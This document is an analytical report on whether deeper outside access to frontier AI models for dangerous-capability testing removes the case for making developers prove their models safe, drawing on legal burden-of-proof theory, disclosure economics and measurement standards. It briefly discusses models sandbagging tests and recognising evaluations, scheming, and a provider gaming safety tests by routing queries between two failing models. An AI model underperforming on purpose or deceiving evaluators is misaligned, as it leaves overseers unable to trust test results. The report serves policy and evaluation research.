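# Would deeper outside access to frontier AI models remove the case for putting the burden of proof on developers?

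## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, the company, and sometimes a government body, tests it for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Proposals for regulating these models often put the burden of proof on the developer, which means the company should have to show that its model is safe enough, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. A common reason given is the asymmetry argument, which is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do and control how outsiders test them. This argument might weaken if outsiders could find out for themselves what a model can do. The question is how much it would weaken, and for which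 parts of the burden.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model next month, and its safety policy requires stronger safeguards before it releases any model that can break into a well-defended network on its own. A government testing body has had the model for a few days, and the model has scored below that threshold. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly short test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The low scores may mean that the model can't break into such a network, or that the testers had too little time to find out how to make it do so. Someone has to decide whether to release the model without knowing which explanation is right.

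### Thresholds and elicitation

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, stated in the developer's policy, at which a model needs stronger safeguards or may not be released at all. Thresholds concern the most a model can do, but a test only records what it did. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, added computation or further training. Under-elicitation occurs when a tester doesn't manage this, so the test result understates what the model can do.

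In an invented example, a tester gives a model 100 hacking exercises, and the threshold is 50 solved. On the first day, with one plain prompt for each exercise, the model solves 20. On the second day, the tester lets it run commands and read the error messages, and it solves 34. With ten attempts at each exercise, it solves 47. After a short round of further training on worked solutions to similar exercises, it solves 58. Only this last step changes the model itself. A report written on the second evening would have given accurate scores but put the model well under the threshold.

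Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, for example if they allow ten attempts at each exercise when a real attacker would get only one. Charnock and colleagues expect more time and access to reduce both kinds of error, since testers can repeat runs and learn more about how people will use the system.

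A low score can also have little to do with the tester's skill. Safety training makes models refuse harmful requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in the results. Testers therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without that training. Separate filters, called classifiers, may block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the tester, so testers ask to have them switched off. Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, is harder to deal with. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, makes sandbagging easier, but a model may recognise a test and still do its best.

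### Three kinds of burden

"Burden of proof" combines at least three things that a rule-maker can assign separately. The duty to produce evidence is the obligation to run the tests and hand over the results. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The third is the cost of testing.

A law could require the developer to run every test and hand over every result, and still allow the release unless the regulator shows that the model is over the threshold. It could also give all the testing to a public laboratory and still block the release unless the results show that the model is under the threshold. Either the state or the developer could pay for the tests, whoever runs them.

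The cost is the least contentious of the three. Brundage and colleagues give estimates that they call very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, $1 million or more for a deeper one, and several million dollars a year for continuous access with specialised technical checks. These sums are small for a frontier company, and staff time or a delayed release probably costs it more. In the more demanding audits they propose, the company must provide access but the auditor's fee must come from another source.

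Production and persuasion are easier to confuse, partly because a failure to produce evidence can settle the question of persuasion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal of access against the company if it lacks adequate justification (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditing standards already provide. A developer who fails to produce evidence then loses on the point that the evidence would have addressed. But an adverse inference can't settle a case where the developer has handed over everything and the results remain unclear.

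The burden of persuasion decides that leftover case. The inconclusive range is the set of test scores at which neither side can prove its claim. In the hacking exercises, suppose everyone agrees that harder work could add up to 30 to a first-day score. A first-day score of 10 then clears the model, and a score of 55 puts it over the threshold. A score from 20 to 49 is inconclusive because harder work might or might not raise it to 50, so the outcome depends on who carries the burden of persuasion. Better access for outsiders may let them produce evidence that only the developer could produce before. It also affects the role of the burden of persuasion by changing the width of the inconclusive range.

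### What access consists of

External assessors and developers agree on little about how outside assessments should run, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies the depth of access as a central difficulty. Part of the difficulty is that "access" covers several things that a developer can grant or withhold separately.

| Form of access | What the developer supplies | What a tester can do with it |
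|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Run question sets and tasks, try out prompts and tools, search for inputs that defeat the safeguards |
| Fine-tuning access | The ability to train the model further on the tester's own data, whether or not its internals are visible | Bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed; estimate what a user or thief could turn the model into |
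| White-box access | The ability to read and change the weights (the model's learned numbers), the activations (the values it computes while working) and the gradients (how its output would shift with small changes) | Calculate attacks instead of guessing them, alter the model's internal state, look for signs of hidden knowledge or sandbagging |
| Model information | Non-public facts such as training data, internal test results, safeguards and the software the model runs in | Aim tests at likely weak points, interpret scores, check the company's claims |
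| Time | Working days between delivery of the model and the deadline | Design tests for this model, repair broken ones, repeat runs |
| Checkpoint | One saved version from a particular point in training, with or without safeguards | Measure the ceiling of ability, follow its growth during training, or see what the public would get, depending on the version |

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum a useful audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee anything about a system's behaviour on untested inputs. This limitation matters for thresholds because a black-box test can show that a model is over a threshold,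 but can only make it more or less plausible that the model is under it.

With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients to compute which small change to an input moves the output towards the forbidden answer, make that change, and repeat. This works best on images, where inputs vary smoothly. Text comes in separate units, so testers of language models use approximations or change the activations directly. White-box access can also provide some evidence that a model lacks a particular flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot predict whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model will not pander to the user's politics than any number of well-behaved answers. They also concede that thorough analysis of a large model's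 internals remained an open problem in 2024. Testers can do all of this without a copy of the weights, through an interface that runs their procedures on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access.

Grey-box access falls between these and gives a partial view of the model's internals. It typically includes log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need tens of thousands of queries to measure that rate, while a tester with log-probabilities can compute the chance of that exact answer from them.

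The usefulness of the access in the upper rows of the table depends on the remaining rows. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning a model well takes code and settings that developers often spend weeks or months working out. A tester with fine-tuning access but only a few days and none of the developer's settings may therefore get little out of it. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the forms of access do not appear to substitute for one another. They divide model information into four groups (training data, the deployed set-up, internal tests and safeguards) and grade each by how much the company discloses. For internal tests, the lowest grade is an assertion, such as a yes-or-no statement that the company's own results do not contradict the outsider's, and the highest includes full reports and transcripts.

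It is easy to overlook which checkpoint, or version of a model, is being tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a long test, so that the version tested differs from the version released. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have sometimes swapped in weaker versions under heavy load without telling evaluators, whose results then apply to a different model from the one they meant to test.

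### Where fine-tuning belongs

Three papers classify fine-tuning in incompatible ways. Casper and colleagues put it under white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class training on the tester's own data as grey-box, and training with the tester's own loss function (the formula that defines error during training) as white-box. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access in one appendix, alongside training data and documentation, but list fine-tuning under system access in another. Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers, so the classifications probably differ because the papers have different purposes, more than because they disagree about facts.

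Using "white-box access" to include fine-tuning still causes confusion. A finding that such access reveals more than prompting could mean that looking inside the model helped, or only that further training did. The two also require very different things of a company. For fine-tuning, a tester can upload examples, have the developer's servers train on them, and query the result without seeing the model's weights. Here, fine-tuning access is therefore a separate category, and white-box access means reading and changing the model's internals.

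### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues group the forms of access into three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with several checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning and the ability to turn the filters on and off, plus limited information and at least 20 business days. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and a detailed account of the company's own testing methods. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and more than 20 business days.

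They match the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the meaning of that word fairly open. They read AL1 as what the Code calls best practice, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as "more innovative" methods, but admit that other readings are possible.

Even AL1 is demanding, and a test of less than a week is too short to meet it. They suggest that AL3 might suit a model with a large jump in capabilities when the decision to deploy depends on the test results. The release decision above comes close to that case. Yet in January 2026 they wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. So by their own scale, the decisions that depend most on outside testing called for a level of access that no outside evaluator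 had yet tried on these models.

### Who the external evaluators are

An external evaluator is any tester outside the developer. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government research body. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests models under voluntary agreements with five large American developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. By November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) was calling the department's testing body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently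 a new name for CAISI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

The private evaluators are few and mostly specialised. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research looks for deception, Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio works on biological risks. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the company with access to some of its internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which the evaluator's access is comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. Most outside testers have much less. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see the model's internals and the whole training process.

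## Why developers' private knowledge is used to justify the burden

The asymmetry argument is that a company should have to prove its case because its staff know more about its models than outsiders do. Not everyone who wants developers to carry the burden relies on this argument, and some rely on it less than a reader might expect.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that developers should "carry the burden of proof" to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Their two reasons are that current tests easily miss problems and that governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly. They mention developers' knowledge of their own systems only afterwards, as something that could support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular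 use. Giving the regulator access to a company's files wouldn't fix weak tests, because the company's own tests are weak too. The worry about government expertise is closer to the asymmetry argument, but it concerns skill more than access.

The same paper asks regulators to require white-box and fine-tuning access for external auditors from the start of a model's development, so it clearly doesn't treat that access as a replacement for the developer's burden. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, would also require both. Developers would have to give affirmative evidence of safety before building a model above a certain amount of computing power, and government inspectors would check the results. Some companies have voluntarily adopted part of this approach. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several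 leading developers refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, although adoption is limited and experts dispute whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, state the asymmetry argument more directly. If the regulator has to prove that a provider breaks the rules, they write, the provider's private knowledge of its data, weights and training gives it considerable room to evade them. Policymakers have therefore proposed shifting the burden to the provider. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

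1. Developers know facts about their models that regulators and the public do not.
2. Developers control what outsiders test, when they test it and how.
3. Developers can produce evidence about their models more cheaply than anyone else can.
4. Developers gain by keeping quiet about bad results, as long as silence costs them nothing.

The conclusion is that developers should have to prove that their models are safe enough.

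The premise about knowledge is strongest for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't find out for themselves which of these systems exist or what they can do. A law may apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the regulator may have no power to ask how much a developer used until it has shown that the law applies. On control, Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

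*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts the premise about silence in terms of statistical testing. An auditor who presumes that a system complies will drop that presumption only if there is strong enough evidence against it, so the provider has no incentive to disclose anything. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the provider has a reason to disclose whatever might change the auditor's mind. The choice of presumption therefore also determines who carries the burden of proof.

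The four premises support the duty to produce evidence more directly than they support the burden of persuasion. It makes sense to require a company to hand over relevant test results it already has. It takes a further argument to conclude that the company should also lose if the results are still unclear after everyone has seen all of them.

### Who can produce the evidence cheaply

Courts have long had to decide which side should bring the evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats this as a problem of keeping costs down. In its model, a plaintiff says something happened, the defendant denies it, and both know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it supports that side's case. The other side never needs to present anything, because it wins by default when the evidence favours it and gains nothing by presenting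 evidence that doesn't.

To apply this to a frontier model, let p be the probability that the model is over a capability threshold, R the regulator's cost of showing that it is, and D the developer's cost of showing that it is not. A regulator with the burden pays R only when the model is over the threshold, so the expected cost is p × R. With the burden on the developer, the expected cost is (1 − p) × D. The regulator should therefore carry the burden when

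p × R < (1 − p) × D.

Suppose the evidence would cost the regulator $3 million and the developer $1 million. If one model in ten is over the threshold, the expected cost is $0.3 million with the burden on the regulator and $0.9 million with the burden on the developer, so the regulator should carry it even though its evidence costs three times as much. If half of all models are over the threshold, the figures are $1.5 million and $0.5 million, so the developer should carry it. But if deeper access brought the regulator's cost down to $1 million, the expected cost with half of all models over the threshold would be $0.5 million either way, and cost would no longer be a reason to put the burden on the developer.

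So cheaper evidence doesn't determine who should carry the burden without some idea of how often models are dangerous. Hay and Spier use the same formula to explain why plaintiffs carry the burden on most issues. In one of their illustrations, 90% of people obey the law and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. The plaintiff should still carry the burden, unless the facts known at the outset are at least six times as likely after a violation as without one. Exceptions arise where the costs are very unequal. In the American tax court, for example, taxpayers have the burden because they have better access to evidence about their own finances.

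By "burden of proof" Hay and Spier mean what this report calls the duty to produce evidence. They put the burden of persuasion into a separate rule about how certain the court must be, and assume that the evidence settles the question once someone presents it, so their model has no inconclusive range. It also counts only the cost of evidence, and leaves out the harm from wrongly releasing an AI model that helps someone build a weapon, which could be far greater than the cost of any amount of testing. However, both sides in Hay and Spier's model already know what the evidence shows, and the court still has to give one of them the burden, so equal knowledge may change who should carry the burden but doesn't remove the need to assign it.

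*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) examines how the burden of proof affects people's behaviour before any dispute arises. It finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentives. That would favour putting the burden on the regulator when the question is whether a developer took enough care, for example in protecting its weights from theft. The implication for capability thresholds is less clear, because a model's abilities depend only partly on how carefully its developer behaved.

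### What silence reveals

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theory that supports the premise about silence. Suppose five developers have models with risk levels from 1 (the lowest) to 5 (the highest). Each developer knows its own model's level and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but it can't fake the proof. The regulator puts tighter restrictions on models it believes are riskier, so every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible.

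If the regulator assigned every silent developer the average risk level of 3, the developers at levels 1 and 2 would disclose, because their actual levels are lower. That would leave levels 3, 4 and 5 silent, with an average of 4, so the developer at level 3 would disclose too. The remaining two would average 4.5, so the developer at level 4 would also disclose. Only the developer at level 5 would have nothing to gain by disclosing, and the regulator could infer its level from its silence. A regulator who understands this can treat any silent developer as a 5 from the start. The four safer developers will then disclose, and the regulator will treat none of the five as riskier than it is.

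Singh and colleagues describe a way for a regulator to use a provider's private knowledge without asking for disclosure or looking inside the model. Providers pay a fee to enter the market and receive a licence whose value depends on test results. Suppose the fee is 100, and the licence is worth 150 if the model passes and nothing if it fails. A provider who knows that its model passes 80% of the time expects to get 120 and enters the market, while one who knows that its model passes half the time expects 75 and stays out.

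They also prove that this fails for some rules. Suppose, for example, that a rule demands an average score above 50 on each of two safety tests. A provider has one model that scores 90 and 20, and another that scores 20 and 90. Both models fail, but a service that sends each question to one of them at random averages 55 on each test and passes. A regulator who sees only the outputs has no simple way to set a licence price that deters this provider but not honest ones. Deeper access would reveal the two failing models behind the service, so in a case like this it makes the developer's burden work better.

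### When the developer does not know either

Both schemes assume that developers know how risky their models are. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, explains why firms may prefer not to find out. Writing about American environmental law, she argues that safety research is expensive and rarely earns a firm anything. A good result shows only that a product didn't cause a few kinds of harm in one setting, and customers tend to discount a manufacturer's claims about the safety of its own products. A bad result can lead to regulation and lawsuits. Under laws that make the regulator or the victim prove harm, a firm is often better off not knowing whether its product is harmful.

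One of her examples is toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous illness that American health officials linked to tampons in 1980. The Center for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, asked manufacturers for their safety research and received almost nothing. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons since 1975, but a court later found that the company had never studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. The agency ran a second study and identified the bacterium responsible within three to four weeks.

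A regulator can also infer less from a developer's silence when some developers don't know their own risk level. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each risk level from 1 to 5, and only one in each pair has tested its model, so the other five have nothing to disclose. Developers who have tested and found a level of 1, 2 or 3 still do better by disclosing, but those who found a 4 or a 5 can now stay silent and be taken for untested. The seven silent developers have an average level of about 3.4, and a regulator who assumes they are all at level 5 will be wrong about five of them.

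The regulator could still treat every silent developer as a 5, but the rule would now be justified as a penalty for not testing. A developer that doesn't test its model gets a 5, whereas one that tests and discloses the result can expect a 3 on average. Wagner would probably approve, since she regards the public's ignorance about a hidden harm as another harm that firms impose on society.

Frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities, so the comparison with the firms she discusses holds only in part. But a developer whose policy requires expensive safeguards once a model's capabilities pass a threshold has a similar reason not to try too hard to elicit them. If it stops early, an inspector who reads all its files will find only the low scores.

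### The case that access removes the argument

Singh and colleagues mention deeper access as an alternative to shifting the burden of proof. Regulators could try to overcome a provider's private knowledge by demanding its weights, gradients and training details, but trade-secret protections often prevent this. If a government testing body does get such access, the need to shift the burden seems to disappear. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* similarly suggests that a rule-maker may want to shift the burden to the provider when the auditor's would be too great, which implies that there is less reason to shift it once the auditor's burden is light.

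The claim is strongest if a testing body can learn the same facts about a model as its developer, at similar cost and without the developer's cooperation. A regulator who has measured a model at level 2 then has no reason to treat it as level 5 just because its developer said nothing. Both parties are equally informed, and courts usually expect the party making a complaint to prove it. Since the state wants to stop the release, it should have to show that the model is over the threshold. The toxic shock case gives this some support, since a public agency found the cause within weeks, with almost no research from the manufacturers.

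I think this argument is sound if its assumptions hold.

 They are demanding, though, and each of the four premises fails or survives for a different reason.

### Access, know-how and resources

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) study lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. They list seven things that the company usually has more of than the other side: the model, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A company can give a tester full access to the first four, but the tester may still lack the expertise, computing power or infrastructure.

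In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the newspapers suing got access to OpenAI's training data but still wanted OpenAI to do more of the searching. OpenAI had set up two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search the data. The Times said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one of the machines disappeared. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machines. The Times then argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. The court appears to have settled on a method in which the newspapers supply web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI searches for them.

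A government testing body is in a better position than a newspaper's lawyers. CAISI has already run dozens of evaluations, and a body that tests several companies' models may learn things that no single company knows. It can also buy computing power if its government pays for it. The gap in know-how and resources may therefore shrink, but legal access won't shrink it without money and staff. Until it shrinks, developers will often still be able to produce evidence more easily than outsiders can.

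Cen and colleagues are more optimistic about gaps in access itself, arguing that one form can often replace another, so fuller documentation and more computing power might make up for limited access to the model. Charnock and colleagues doubt this for tests of dangerous capabilities. Both may be right, because a lawsuit often depends on one disputed fact that several kinds of evidence could establish, whereas a capability test is meant to find the most a model can do, and leaving out one method could mean missing it.

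Technical access also doesn't give outsiders everything the developer knows. For example, an inspector can't ask to test an internal model without knowing that it exists. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Who decides on the access

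If access depends on the developer's consent, the developer still controls the test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning pursue its own goals while hiding them from its developer. It concludes that external review is only as useful as the information, structure and access the developer provides. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows what is in a black-box test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

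Outsiders who go to court for access don't always get it. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. The people asking for the code had to show why they needed it, which was hard to do without seeing it. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court did grant access. The defence could point to a similar program, FST, whose owner had been ordered by another court to produce its code. An audit of that code had revealed a design choice that wasn't apparent from the documentation and that made FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it. Access to FST's code clearly taught outsiders something, but they got that access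 only because a court forced the owner to provide it.

If access is voluntary, the regulator also has to decide what a refusal means, just as it had to decide what silence meant. A developer has every reason to let testers in if it expects a good result, but may look for reasons to delay if it expects a bad one. The regulator may be right to hold a refusal against the developer, but doing so again puts a burden on the developer.

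A law can avoid this by making access compulsory. The developer then has to set up secure access, supply engineers who can explain the system, reveal trade secrets and perhaps delay the release. Hay and Spier count the costs of compelled disclosure as part of the cost of evidence, including the time one side spends searching files that contain nothing useful. Companies regard such demands as a burden. In the newspapers' case, OpenAI objected to what it called nearly 500 million requests that it admit particular facts. Compulsory access therefore changes the developer's duty to produce evidence but doesn't remove it, because the developer has to supply what others need to produce that evidence.

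A developer's silence may still be informative even when outside access is compulsory and well funded. In the example with five developers, suppose outside tests, which give only a lower bound, show that a model's risk level is at least 3, so it could be 3, 4 or 5. A developer at level 3 still gains by proving it. Once that developer has done so, a developer at level 4 gains by doing the same, so silence still points to level 5. Access narrows the range of risk levels to which the argument applies, but the argument still holds within that range. It fails completely only if the developer knows nothing more than the testers do.

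In that case, both sides may still be unsure what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues' point about weak tests then matters most, and it is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on private knowledge. But weak tests can also make the developer's burden very heavy. *Taking control* admits that AI experts don't yet know how to show affirmative safety. If that's right, a requirement to show it would amount to a ban on the models covered. Bengio and colleagues instead propose large safety margins, which could shrink as tests improve.

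### Grounds that do not depend on private knowledge

Some reasons for putting the burden on developers would still apply even if regulators knew everything developers know. Wagner argues that those who create and profit from a hidden harm should be responsible for producing information about it. The review of DeepMind's safety case recommends that the company write the case itself, because it takes responsibility for releasing the model. Developers are also usually the ones who can retrain a model or add safeguards to it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) appeals to practice in established high-risk industries, where the developer or manufacturer has to show that risks are acceptable. Better access doesn't refute any of these reasons, but they need their own defence. Profiting from a model may justify making its developer pay for the tests without justifying ruling against the developer when the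 results are unclear. The ability to fix a model matters only if something needs fixing, which is often what the two sides disagree about. A rule based on who creates the risk also has to account for the people who would lose the benefits of a safe model because its developer couldn't prove it was safe.

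## What better access does to a pass/fail decision

Better access can change the width of the inconclusive range, and the number of safe models a regulator would hold back for lack of proof depends on that width. Manufacturers have long had a similar problem. When a part measures very close to the specification limit, the supplier and the customer have to decide whether it counts as good.

### The rule for measured parts

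ISO 14253-1 is the international standard for settling such cases when the specification concerns a part's dimensions. India adopted its current text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). Under the standard, measurement uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying", meaning whoever is trying to prove that the part does or doesn't meet the specification.

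Suppose a shaft may be at most 50.00 mm thick, and the inspector's measurements are accurate to within 0.02 mm. A supplier needs a reading of 49.98 mm or less to prove that the shaft is good, and a customer needs 50.02 mm or more to prove that it is defective. Between those readings is the inconclusive range, which the standard calls the uncertainty zone, where neither can prove their case. A shaft in this zone counts as bad if the burden of proof is on the supplier, and as good if it is on the customer. A reseller with a reading of 50.01 mm can't justify sending the shaft back or guarantee it to the next buyer.

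Measurement uncertainty counts against the party that has to prove a claim, even if that party hires an independent laboratory to do the measuring. By analogy, if a developer has to show that its model is below a capability threshold, an unclear result counts against the developer even when a government testing body ran the test.

The standard doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. It notes that suppliers customarily provide proof of conformity, and it applies only where the two parties haven't agreed on another rule. It also covers only measured quantities such as lengths, so anyone who applies its reasoning to AI test scores can't cite the standard as authority for doing so.

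A more general guide, OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, treats the choice of rule as a business or policy decision. In one of its examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. The guide calls this guarded rejection, and it puts the burden on the police. Guarded acceptance puts the burden on the party being tested. A maker of ball bearings whose limit is 2 micrometres of wobble might ship only those that measure under 1.7, so that no more than 0.1% of its output is both defective and shipped. The maker then runs a risk of about 7.5% of scrapping a good bearing.

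Under another rule, called simple acceptance or shared risk, a reading inside the limit passes and a reading outside it fails, with no safety margin on either side. This would remove the inconclusive range on paper, but a decision made right at the limit has up to a 50% chance of being wrong, so people who use the rule usually also cap the measurement uncertainty they will accept.

The burden of persuasion works like a pass mark, because moving it in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Access works more like a better measuring instrument, which can reduce both. In one of the guide's illustrations, which uses simple acceptance, a measuring system five times as precise cuts the risk of passing a bad item from about 0.1% to 0.04%, and the risk of failing a good one from about 1.5% to 0.07%.

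### Three models and a threshold of 50%

The hacking example near the start treated test scores as exact. A more realistic calculation has to allow for luck in the choice of tasks as well as for under-elicitation. Suppose a model is over the threshold if its full ability would let it solve more than 50% of tasks of a certain kind, and the tester has 200 such tasks. If the model solves a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% interval extends above and below p by

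m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model solves 30% of 200 tasks, its score has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 6.4 percentage points. This formula assumes that the tasks are like a random sample from a much larger pool and that success on one doesn't affect success on another. If many tasks are near-copies of each other, the true margin is wider.

Under-elicitation is a different kind of error because it only pushes scores down, so running more tasks doesn't average it out. OIML's guide assumes that the tester has already corrected for any known error of this kind. When the cause of such an error is poorly understood, the statistics handbook from NIST, the American standards agency, advises reporting the measurement as taken and adjusting its uncertainty. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt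 and Parry, 1997) shows that this makes the interval lopsided. In its example, a machine reads 4 micrometres short on average and has an ordinary margin of about 10.6 micrometres, so the upper limit is 14.6 micrometres above the reading and the lower limit is only 6.6 below it.

To allow for under-elicitation, the calculation here adds 20 points to the upper bound if the tester had only black-box access, and 4 points after fine-tuning. These figures are illustrative, since experiments give some reason to expect a smaller shortfall after fine-tuning but don't establish its size. Phillips and colleagues also adjusted the lower bound, because they had measured their machine's error. The calculation here doesn't change the lower bound, because the allowance is only an upper limit on a shortfall that may be zero.

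A developer with the burden of persuasion must get the upper bound under 50%, and a regulator with the burden must get the lower bound over 50%.

| Model and test | Score | Lower bound | Upper bound | If the developer must prove its case | If the regulator must prove its case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, prompting | 30% | 23.6% | 56.4% | Hold back | Release |
| A, fine-tuning | 36% | 29.3% | 46.7% | Release | Release |
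| B, prompting | 38% | 31.3% | 64.7% | Hold back | Release |
| B, fine-tuning | 46% | 39.1% | 56.9% | Hold back | Release |
| C, prompting | 45% | 38.1% | 71.9% | Hold back | Release |
| C, fine-tuning | 60% | 53.2% | 70.8% | Hold back | Hold back |

After prompting, the burden of persuasion decides all three cases. Every model scored under 50%, but none can be shown to be under the threshold once the allowance is included. After fine-tuning, A passes and C fails regardless of who carries the burden, and only B's result still depends on it.

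Earlier editions of ISO 14253-1 set the margin at 2 standard uncertainties, close to the 1.96 used here. The current edition, from 2017, requires one-sided 95% confidence, which usually takes only 1.65 standard uncertainties. Using it would cut the margin near the threshold from about 7 points to about 6 and would not change any outcome in the table.

### The width of the inconclusive range

With a threshold T, a sampling margin m and an allowance a, a model clearly passes if its score is below T − m − a, and it clearly fails if its score is above T + m. The inconclusive range lies between those two points, so its width is

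(T + m) − (T − m − a) = 2m + a.

For 200 tasks, m is about 7 points near the threshold. The range is therefore about 33 points wide after black-box testing (rather than 34, because the margin shrinks a little at lower scores) and about 18 after fine-tuning. It would be about 14 with no allowance. A black-box tester can't settle the case if the model solves 49 to 113 of the 200 tasks. After fine-tuning, that range narrows to 79 to 113.

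More tasks would help too, but only with m:

| Number of tasks | Black-box testing (20-point allowance) | Fine-tuning (4-point allowance) | No allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34 points | 18 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 26 points | 10 points | 6 points |

A black-box tester who runs 1,000 tasks still has a wider inconclusive range than a tester who fine-tunes the model and runs 200. Running more tasks could not narrow the black-box range below 20 points. If the three models kept their prompted scores on 1,000 tasks, the results would still be inconclusive for all three. Model A would come closest to a verdict, with an upper bound of 52.8%.

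Access can also affect the sampling margin. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can reduce the variance of a result, and that rate limits on public models can stop outsiders from collecting enough results for statistical significance. But under these assumptions, most of the gain from deeper access comes through the allowance.

Better access therefore reduces the number of cases in which the burden of persuasion matters, but some remain. How much this matters depends on how many models score near the threshold. If a company's successive models gained 10 points each on the test, three or four releases in a row would fall in a 34-point range, and one or two would fall in an 18-point range. The burden would still decide the outcome for at least one model as the company's scores passed the threshold, and that may be the release people argue about most.

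Model B could remain undecided even with better access and more testing. If it still scored 46% on 1,000 tasks after fine-tuning, its bounds would be 42.9% and 53.1%, on either side of the 50% threshold. Even with unlimited tasks, its score plus the 4-point allowance would be exactly 50%, so its upper bound could never fall below the threshold. The tester would need a good reason to use a smaller allowance.

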